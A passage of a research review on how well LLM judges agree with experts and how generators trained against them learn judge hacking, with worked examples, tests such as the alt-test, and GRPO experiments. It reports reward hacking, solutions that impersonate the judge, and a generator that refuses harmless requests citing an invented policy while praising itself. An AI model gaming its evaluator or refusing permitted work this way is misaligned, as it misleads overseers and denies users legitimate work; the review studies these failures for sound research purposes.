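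In law, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranges from close to very little. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review 50 appeal cases. The LLM judge's κ with them was 0.45 on a categorical prediction, and its rank correlations ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. The paper calls this alignment "robust", which is too strong a word for the lower figures.

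*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) recruited nine qualified legal experts and had three of them score 50 simulated cases on each of three outcomes. LLM judges hardly agreed with the experts on how satisfied the parties would be, but the experts hardly agreed with one another either. The table below compares judge-expert agreement with agreement among experts in the studies that report both on the same measure.

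| What the raters judged | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two nutrition answers | Raw agreement | 64% | 75% |
| Better of two mental-health answers | Raw agreement | 60% | 72% |
| Whether a model refused an emergency patient appropriately | κ | 0.77–0.87 | 0.90 |
| Satisfaction of parties in a mediation | κ | 0.23–0.36 | 0.34 |

Two other legal studies found opposite kinds of error. In the first, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several LLMs took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and marked their papers. It scored every paper higher than the examining committee did and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee listed.

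By contrast, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict when marking answers about statutes. It agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time (κ of about 0.74). It accepted only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were underspecified. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who were not legal specialists. They had official answers to compare with, so the task was closer to matching an answer key than to exercising legal judgement.

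### Which errors matter once a model trains on the verdicts

Two judges can have the same agreement with an expert and have very different effects on a tuning loop. It helps to split a judge's score J for an output x into parts:

J(x) = E(x) + b + g(x) + e

E is the score the expert would give. The constant b is the judge's general leniency (or strictness, if negative). The term g depends on the output's content and covers mistakes such as missing a drug interaction that the judge doesn't know about. The term e is random error, which changes from one verdict to the next.

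Random errors tend to cancel because training averages over thousands of verdicts. Their main effect is added expense, since the loop needs more verdicts to learn the same thing. They do more harm if the loop keeps only the highest-scoring output from each large batch, because some of those outputs will have scored highest by luck. Repeating the judgment can reduce random error.

A judge that adds the same number of points to every score often does no harm. If a loop compares two outputs for the same question, the added points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. They matter when the loop has a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of seven out of ten, a judge that adds two points will pass answers that the expert would have given a five. They also matter near the top of the scale, where a lenient judge gives full marks to answers of different quality, so the scores no longer show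 which answer is better.

Judge errors that depend on an answer's content don't cancel in a comparison or shrink with more verdicts. They make certain wrong answers score higher than right ones, and training produces more of whatever scores higher. Suppose a judge agrees with the expert on everything except one kind of unsafe dosage advice. If that advice makes up 10% of a chatbot's answers before training, agreement is 90%. If training raises it to 40% of answers, agreement falls to 60%, although the judge hasn't changed.

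*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that LLM judges were more permissive than clinicians about whether a model had shown enough uncertainty. The extra leniency was concentrated in cases where the clinical information did not settle the answer. A generator trained on those verdicts could learn to sound confident in those cases.

Pooling judges helped only to a limited extent in that study. GPT-5.5 alone had a κ of 0.26 with the stricter of two clinicians on 50 items, and it approved 17 responses that the clinician did not. Requiring all four judges to approve cut that to eight or nine and raised κ to 0.56, but one of the four, Grok, did about as well on its own. The sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but the result gives little reason to expect a panel of LLMs to supply knowledge that its members lack. The missing avoidance labels in *SycoEval-EM*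 also came from a panel vote.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

These measures don't establish how much agreement is enough. A κ of 0.34 would be very poor for the emergency-care task, but the legal experts reached only that level of agreement with one another on satisfaction. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the LLM with individual human annotators, using a procedure called the alt-test.

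1. At least three people label the same random sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100, and the LLM labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside. For each output, the researcher calculates how well the LLM's label matches the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator's label matches them. With categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.
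3. The researcher counts how often the LLM matched at least as well as the absent annotator, and how often the annotator matched at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and applies a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

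Suppose dietitians A and B and the LLM accept an answer, but dietitian C rejects it. With C set aside, the LLM matches both remaining dietitians and C matches neither, so the LLM wins. With A set aside, A and the LLM both match B but not C, so they tie.

The allowance reflects that an LLM is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the allowance is largest when the LLM replaces the most expensive people. With ε at 0.2, an LLM that matched the group better than a dietitian on 14 of 100 answers, worse on 20 and equally well on 66 would usually still win the test. This may be reasonable for labelling a dataset, but it is riskier for training, where the generator can learn to exploit the cases in which the LLM did worse.

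Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting, but success depended on what the annotators were judging. On images of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test can also fail in the same way as raw agreement. In one dataset of news summaries, the experts gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. An LLM that always gave the top score would tie with the experts often enough to pass. A small model, Mistral, did pass on that criterion, and it was the only LLM whose scores were about as lopsided as the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to outputs with rare labels. A team using the test for a tuning loop should probably apply this correction by default, because the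 rare labels are often the rejections.

### The AltRA-Test

The alt-test sets aside one person at a time, so it needs the same people to label the whole sample. That is impractical if an expert has time for only a few long documents. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AltRA-Test, which needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't require knowing who gave them. It measures whether the labels still agree with each other after an LLM's label replaces one of the human labels.

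1. Draw a random sample of items from the labelled set, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once.
2. For each item, draw three human labels. Together these form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the LLM's label to form the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's α for the human panel (R_h) and for the mixed panel (R_m).
5. Add a margin to the difference between the two, then repeat the whole procedure with new random samples. Omar and colleagues used 300 repetitions.

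The calculation in each repetition is:

adjusted gap = (R_m − R_h) + c · (k_c / k) · (1 − R_h)

The first bracket is the change in agreement when the LLM joins, and the rest is the margin. The constant c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the researcher will accept, and Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. The panel size is k, and k_c is the panel size for which they calibrated c. Both are 3 in their experiments, so the fraction equals 1. The LLM passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

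Suppose three agronomists have an agreement of 0.60. Their disagreement is 0.40, and the allowed drop is 10% of that, or 0.04. The mixed panel's agreement must therefore be above 0.56, by enough to rule out a lucky sample. If the agronomists' agreement were 0.90, the allowed drop would be only 0.01.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every format, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, LLMs passed in 71 of these pairs (35%). Counting a pair as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded raised the total to 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

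Whether an LLM passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every LLM passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but all of them failed on four other datasets. On one of these four, called Loneliness, the human panel's agreement was 0.90, while the best mixed panel reached only 0.61 with the default prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

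One image dataset came with correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of LLMs that were better than the human annotators passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were worse. On the real datasets, LLMs that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 111. If three experts each labelled 100 outputs at five minutes per output, they would spend 25 hours in total, which is modest compared with the time most training projects take.

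### What a pass leaves open in a tuning loop

Finding three qualified people for the alt-test can be harder than paying for their time. The cancer laboratory that used FRAGMENTA had only two chemists, and many tuning loops have a single expert. With two annotators, the test only shows which of them the LLM resembles more.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant for a team with one trusted expert. The expert and several less qualified people label the same sample, and the test compares how well the LLM and each less qualified person match the expert. For example, a team with one agronomist could recruit three agronomy students. A pass would show that the LLM is a better stand-in than a student, which is useful if a student is the realistic alternative. It wouldn't show that the LLM is as good as a second agronomist. A team could also make its LLM look better by recruiting weak students.

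Both tests also judge an LLM against whichever people labelled the data. Omar and colleagues advise against using the AltRA-Test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations an LLM that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. The test also cannot detect a mistake that the LLM and the annotators share, and a pass can hide poor agreement with a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed against all annotators combined, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues compared them with Latinx annotators alone.

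The biggest limitation for a tuning loop is that both tests use a fixed set of outputs, which a team normally collects before training changes the generator. Agreement can drop sharply on unfamiliar material. In one study in the review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. The researchers made those alterations deliberately, whereas training changes a generator's outputs in whatever direction raises its score. Statistical corrections that use expert labels to remove a judge's average bias have the same problem if the labels come from old outputs.

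### Are the human labels a sound standard?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using the social-science distinction between reliability (getting consistent results) and validity (measuring the right thing). Random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

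Their argument is that researchers usually defend LLM judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human scores, which is persuasive only if the human scores measure what they are supposed to. Chehbouni and colleagues cite earlier reviews of how researchers collect human ratings of generated text, which found vague instructions, missing definitions and confusion about what expertise the raters needed. If the human labels are poor, a judge that matches them closely is also a poor measure.

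Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, the dataset of news summaries on which Mistral did well. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated qualities such as fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers used the same human ratings to validate LLM judges but gave the judges different tasks. One supplied its own definition of fluency, another gave none, and some used a different scale or asked for a choice between two summaries. A high correlation in those papers is hard to interpret because the LLM and the human annotators weren't doing the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLMs mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and sometimes apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt.

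The criticism applies most strongly to general text ratings by people with little training. A physician who marks a dosage as dangerous has a clearer standard than a crowd worker rating fluency. But the criticism can apply to specialist labels too. The ten German-speaking physicians agreed reasonably well on whether an answer was correct, but their agreement on question difficulty was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's α.

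### Can a noisy judge still rank systems?

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank systems correctly if its errors are random. Suppose system A gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and a judge identifies the better answer 70% of the time. The judge will prefer A on 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over 1,000 questions, it has about a 99% chance of ranking A ahead.

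In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), three LLM judges from different companies scored the same 1,300 samples and ranked the models in similar orders, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.85 between them. The main judge also had a κ of 0.91 with human experts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges produced almost identical rankings. This is weaker evidence of agreement with experts, because the judges could share a preference that a magistrate would reject.

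Other comparisons with people have found weaker agreement. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that LLM judges' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, five LLMs each judged 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine systems. Compared with the ranking from human votes, two of the LLMs each reversed two of the 36 pairs of systems (τ = 0.89), two others each reversed six, and the last reversed 15, only slightly better than chance. A majority vote of all five did worse than the best single judges. The low-cost Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite matched the human votes more closely than two larger Claude models did.

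The ranking argument applies only in part to tuning loops. Training also averages over many verdicts, so it can tolerate much random error. But it relies on differences between individual answers from the same generator, which are often smaller than the differences between rival systems, and it optimizes for answers that score well. A systematic error that did not affect the order of nine finished systems could therefore still misdirect training.

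A good ranking also can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. In the preregistered study, all five rankings, including the one with 15 reversed pairs, were consistent with judges whose disagreements with people were purely random. With only nine systems, random and systematic errors can produce the same τ. Distinguishing them required checking which companies' models each judge favoured.

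## Why can agent scores rise while quality does not?

What a generator learns from a judge depends on how many of the accepted outputs are good, which depends on both the generator and the judge.

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of a chatbot's good answers and 30% of its bad ones, and the chatbot is then trained on the accepted answers. If 50 of 100 answers are good, the judge accepts 45 good answers and 15 bad ones, so 75% of the training answers are good. If a weaker chatbot gives only 10 good answers, a judge with the same error rates accepts 9 good answers and 27 bad ones, so only 25% of the training answers are good.

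Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks down the acceptance rate in the same way:

acceptance = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false acceptance rate)

The acceptance rate can rise because the generator gives more right answers or because the judge accepts more of its wrong ones, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. The rate can overstate the generator's accuracy by at most the share of its answers that are wrong, which is five percentage points for a generator that is right 95% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

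### How training reinforces accepted errors

Filtering outputs once with this judge raises the share of good answers from 50% to 75%, but repeating the loop can cause problems. Suppose that after each round the generator produces each kind of answer in the same proportions as the judge accepted them. If the judge's mistakes are random, so that every bad answer has a 30% chance of acceptance, the share of good answers keeps rising, from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%.

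Now suppose the judge always accepts one kind of mistake, such as leaving out a safety warning, and always rejects the others. Of the first 100 answers, 50 are good, 15 leave out the warning and 35 are bad in other ways. The judge still accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones in this first batch, but training has a different result.

| Rounds of training | Good answers | Answers the judge accepts |
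|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 93% |
| 10 | 54% | 95% |
| 20 | 29% | 97% |

The first round removes the mistakes that the judge can recognise. After that, the judge accepts every answer that is missing a warning but only nine in ten good answers, so answers with this flaw become more common each round even though the acceptance rate never falls.

Agent scores can rise without quality improving when the generator learns to produce outputs that the judge rewards although they are wrong or poor. This is called judge hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as optimisation pressure that builds up on the judge's biases while true quality stays flat or falls. It can also happen in loops that edit a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports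 that an optimiser learned to use words that its judge scored highly.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

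GRPO calculates each answer's advantage from the judge's scores alone. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5. When all eight get the same score, the group gives no learning signal, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) notes. A wrong answer gets the full 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts.

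### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers had often seen models trained too far against a learned reward, but measuring the effect with human labels was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the humans with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a generator against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's scores for its answers.

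The proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern, called over-optimisation, appeared in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where the generator produces n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original generator using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas describe the gold score:

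best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the rate at which the proxy's errors cancel them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it.

Larger reward models and more labels both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, which many teams use to keep a model close to its starting point, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

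Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls, so there must be another cause, such as errors that depend on an answer's content. Gao and colleagues showed that with independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops. When such noise varies as much as the quality does, about half of the apparent gain is real.

The gold standard in this experiment was a model, so a team can't use the curves to determine when human experts would stop seeing improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived a new formula that fits their results closely, but their gold standard is also a model.

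### Mathematics with a checkable answer

In school mathematics, researchers can replace the gold model with the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Each judge was an LLM that assessed whether the final answer was correct, given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". The judges did not change during training.

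Wang tested 12 judge-generator pairs, using eight different judges. The table shows some of the results on 200 problems that the generators had not trained on. The last two rows come from a control in which the generator earned a reward only for correct answers.

| Source of reward | Generator | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
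| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Correct answer | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.32 | – |
| Correct answer | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pair, which is about the size of a chance fluctuation with 200 problems. These runs therefore don't follow Gao and colleagues' curve, in which quality improves before it falls.

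The control, which rewarded correct answers, helps show how much of this the judges caused. In a larger test on 500 problems, it raised the 1.5B generator's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same training could improve that model when the reward was right. The 0.5B generator gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under a judge may be due to the short training or the model's small size. But its accuracy held steady under the correct reward and collapsed under the weakest judge, so the judge probably caused the collapse.

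Accuracy during training was misleading too. Under the 3B judge, the share of the 0.5B generator's training answers that were correct rose from 0.24 to a peak of 0.39. Wang found that the generator had mostly become more consistent. Its randomly sampled answers moved closer to the answer it would give if it always chose the most likely next word, and that answer was no more accurate than before.

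Most of the wrong answers that judges came to accept look like ordinary student mistakes. One that the 7B judge accepted is right until the last step, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Of the 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang classified, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than rejected ones, so a length limit would not have removed them.

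### Does the judge need to be much stronger than the generator?

Wang's results are evidence against the theory that hacking depends on the gap in ability between judge and generator. Wang compared a 3B judge of a 0.5B generator with a 7B judge of a 1.5B generator. The 3B judge had the larger advantage, at about six times its generator's size compared with about five times for the 7B judge. If the gap were decisive, the 3B judge's generator should have taken at least as long to reach Wang's main threshold for hacking, but it got there 3.5 times sooner.

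Judge quality predicted the depth of hacking better than the gap did. Wang measured judge quality before training as AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The depth of hacking is how far the false acceptance rate moves from its starting value towards 100%. Across the 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to be hacked less deeply. The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

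Even so, 12 pairs are too few to settle the question. The interval for the difference between those two correlations reaches zero, and neither judge quality nor the gap clearly predicted how soon hacking began. A judge's size is also an unreliable guide to its quality across model families. With the 0.5B generator, hacking reached a depth of 37% for a 7B Qwen judge, 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge.

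Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator that overtakes its judge. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The paper is mainly about debate as a remedy, but its version without debate shows what happens when a capable generator trains against a weaker judge.

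The generator's accuracy on unseen problems first rose to about 73%, compared with 77% when training rewarded correct answers directly. It then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. Hacking came faster when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

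A team could have saved the model at its peak only if it knew when the peak occurred. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had the correct answers. In a field without an answer key, a team could not have told from the reward when to stop.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust a stronger judge as a check on a model trained against a smaller one. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the stronger "gold" judge, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three generators, each with four to eight billion parameters, to answer general requests such as writing an essay.

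Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before scoring. Both kinds agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed test set, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.88 for a 14B judge that didn't reason and 0.86 for a 4B judge that did.

The judges affected training very differently. Generators trained with non-reasoning judges earned close to full marks from those judges, but their scores from the gold judge eventually dropped. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the drop but did not prevent it. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its α to 0.90, but the generators still hacked it. An audit of agreement on old outputs would have missed the difference between the judges.

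With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the generator based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add text praising its own refusal. When a user asked for a short essay about habits that lead to success, the generator refused, and the gold judge gave the refusal nine out of nine. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

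The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against this kind of manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed. The outputs also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That score ranked the generator, an eight-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5 even though it refused to write.

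A stronger LLM is therefore not a sufficient check on a weaker one. The small judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they shared some of its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the generators hacked the small judges but did not get high gold scores, so the gold judge did reveal the problem. GPT-4.1's verdicts are harder to explain away, although the generators based on Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, and newer judges may recognise this trick. A person who read a few of the refusals would have noticed the trick immediately.

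### Predicting which flaw the generator will find

A judge usually has several weaknesses, and a team that plans to train against it would like to know which one matters most. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that two numbers decide this. A flaw can grow only if the generator sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product exposure:

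exposure = (share of outputs with the flaw) × (judge's false acceptance rate for that flaw)

Multiplying this by the number of outputs in a training step gives the expected number of times per step that training rewards the flaw. Lyu and colleagues used 256 outputs per step. The table shows two of their runs against the same judge, each with two flaws they deliberately introduced.

| Run | Flaw | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first? |
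|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The judge accepted flaw B 90% of the time in both runs, but the generator exploited B before the other flaws only in run 2, where it initially produced B more than twice as often as in run 1. Someone who tested only the judge would have predicted that B would be exploited first in both runs. Someone who counted only how often the generator initially produced each flaw would have predicted C in run 2.

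In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator was trained on mathematics problems in 36 runs with seven judges. These judges could see the reference answer, unlike Wang's. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct with no solution. The generator began to exploit a flaw in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of those runs and was the generator's most frequent flaw in only two.

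A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the generator would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 97.9%, yet the generator exploited it on hard problems in all three runs. Its developers had built it from a model that scored 93.3%, which the generator exploited in one run out of three. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept some of the empty answers.

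Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It began in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with introduced flaws, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. GRPO may explain this difference because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so an accepted answer gains more when acceptance is rare. Early in training, the judges accepted only about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

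A team can use exposure as an audit before training. It lists the flaws it knows about, measures how often the judge accepts each one, samples the generator to see how often each occurs, and multiplies the two rates. Lyu and colleagues used about 4,000 samples for each pairing of starting model and problem set, equal to roughly 5% of the outputs in one training run. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

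The audit predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the predicted flaw in two runs, exploitation of another flaw began only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. A team that repairs one flaw should therefore recalculate the exposure of the rest before it starts training.

Lyu and colleagues also had to induce the exploitation by fine-tuning the generator to give empty answers, which it had originally given in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. In the main runs, empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, with two flaws making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, exposure again identified the first flaw every time. These runs test the prediction well, but they can't show how often exploitation would arise without such fine-tuning.

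### What carries over to expert work

Most of the clearest evidence comes from small models and from mathematics, where researchers can count wrong answers. Specialist work involves larger models and errors that are harder to count. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists with larger models, but a team can probably learn little about its own system from the speed and depth of hacking in Wang's runs. Crude flaws may also matter less with newer judges. Lyu and colleagues tested one recent judge that accepted each of their empty answers at most 1.5% of the time, and they considered it too robust to be worth training against.

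Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics and checked its answers with a panel of three leading LLMs. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, that figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also kept improving with the stronger judge, so some of the progress was real.

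Even with the stronger judge, training reduced quality in ways the rubrics did not measure. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions. Without a rubric, the same three LLMs preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

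*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in clinical advice. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these required it not to bury the referral in text.

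The reward explains much of the gap between scores and quality. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit the most important advice and still raise its score by naming one more item. Length was more a symptom than the cause, because cutting the answers by 42% did not restore their quality.

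In both medical studies, LLMs rather than clinicians judged the trained models' answers. LLMs applied the physicians' criteria in one study and made up the panel in the other, so both have the weakness that Liu and colleagues exposed. The studies are good evidence that scores can diverge in medicine, but weaker evidence of how much worse a doctor would think the answers had become.

Specialist loops may be more vulnerable than loops on easy mathematics, because a generator that is often wrong gives the judge more errors to accept and fewer correct answers to choose instead. Zhou's results fit this pattern. When he made a model answer school problems without working through them, training against its own verdicts raised acceptance from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When the model could reason first and was right more than three quarters of the time, the gap between acceptance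 and accuracy was only about 0.1.

Ordinary specialist mistakes are also likely to be far more common than the empty answers that Lyu and colleagues had to introduce. Suppose a crop-advice chatbot recommends a treatment at the wrong growth stage in 4% of its answers, and the judge accepts half of those. It recommends a withdrawn pesticide in 1% of its answers, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Accepted timing errors then make up 2% of all answers, and accepted pesticide errors 0.9%, so training would probably reinforce the timing error first, even though the judge is worse at catching the pesticide. An agronomist would still have to identify both mistakes before anyone could measure them.

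## When does the agent repeat the generator's mistakes?

A judge does damage when the errors it tends to miss are the ones the generator makes. This happens more often than it would by chance, because LLMs learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's outputs.

The agent can repeat the generator's mistakes through three mechanisms, which call for different remedies. It may favour text like its own (self-preference). Both models may lack the same knowledge or have learned the same false claim (shared error). The agent may also rely on the generator's account of its work and accept a report of success without evidence that the work succeeded.

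### What shared errors cost

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions about crop diseases and gets 20 wrong. The judge answers each question too, also gets 20 wrong, and accepts the generator's answer whenever the two match. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on only 4 questions (20% of 20), so the judge accepts at most 4 wrong answers. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the generator, it accepts all 20.

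| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both models get wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | At most 20% | 100% |
| All answers that the judge accepts | At most 68% | 100% |
| Accepted answers that are right | At least 94% | 80% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but when it shares all of the generator's errors, it filters none of them out. Training can also entrench these errors, because if the generator happens to answer one of those 20 questions correctly, the judge rejects the answer and training pushes the generator back towards the wrong one.

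### Do judges favour their own text?

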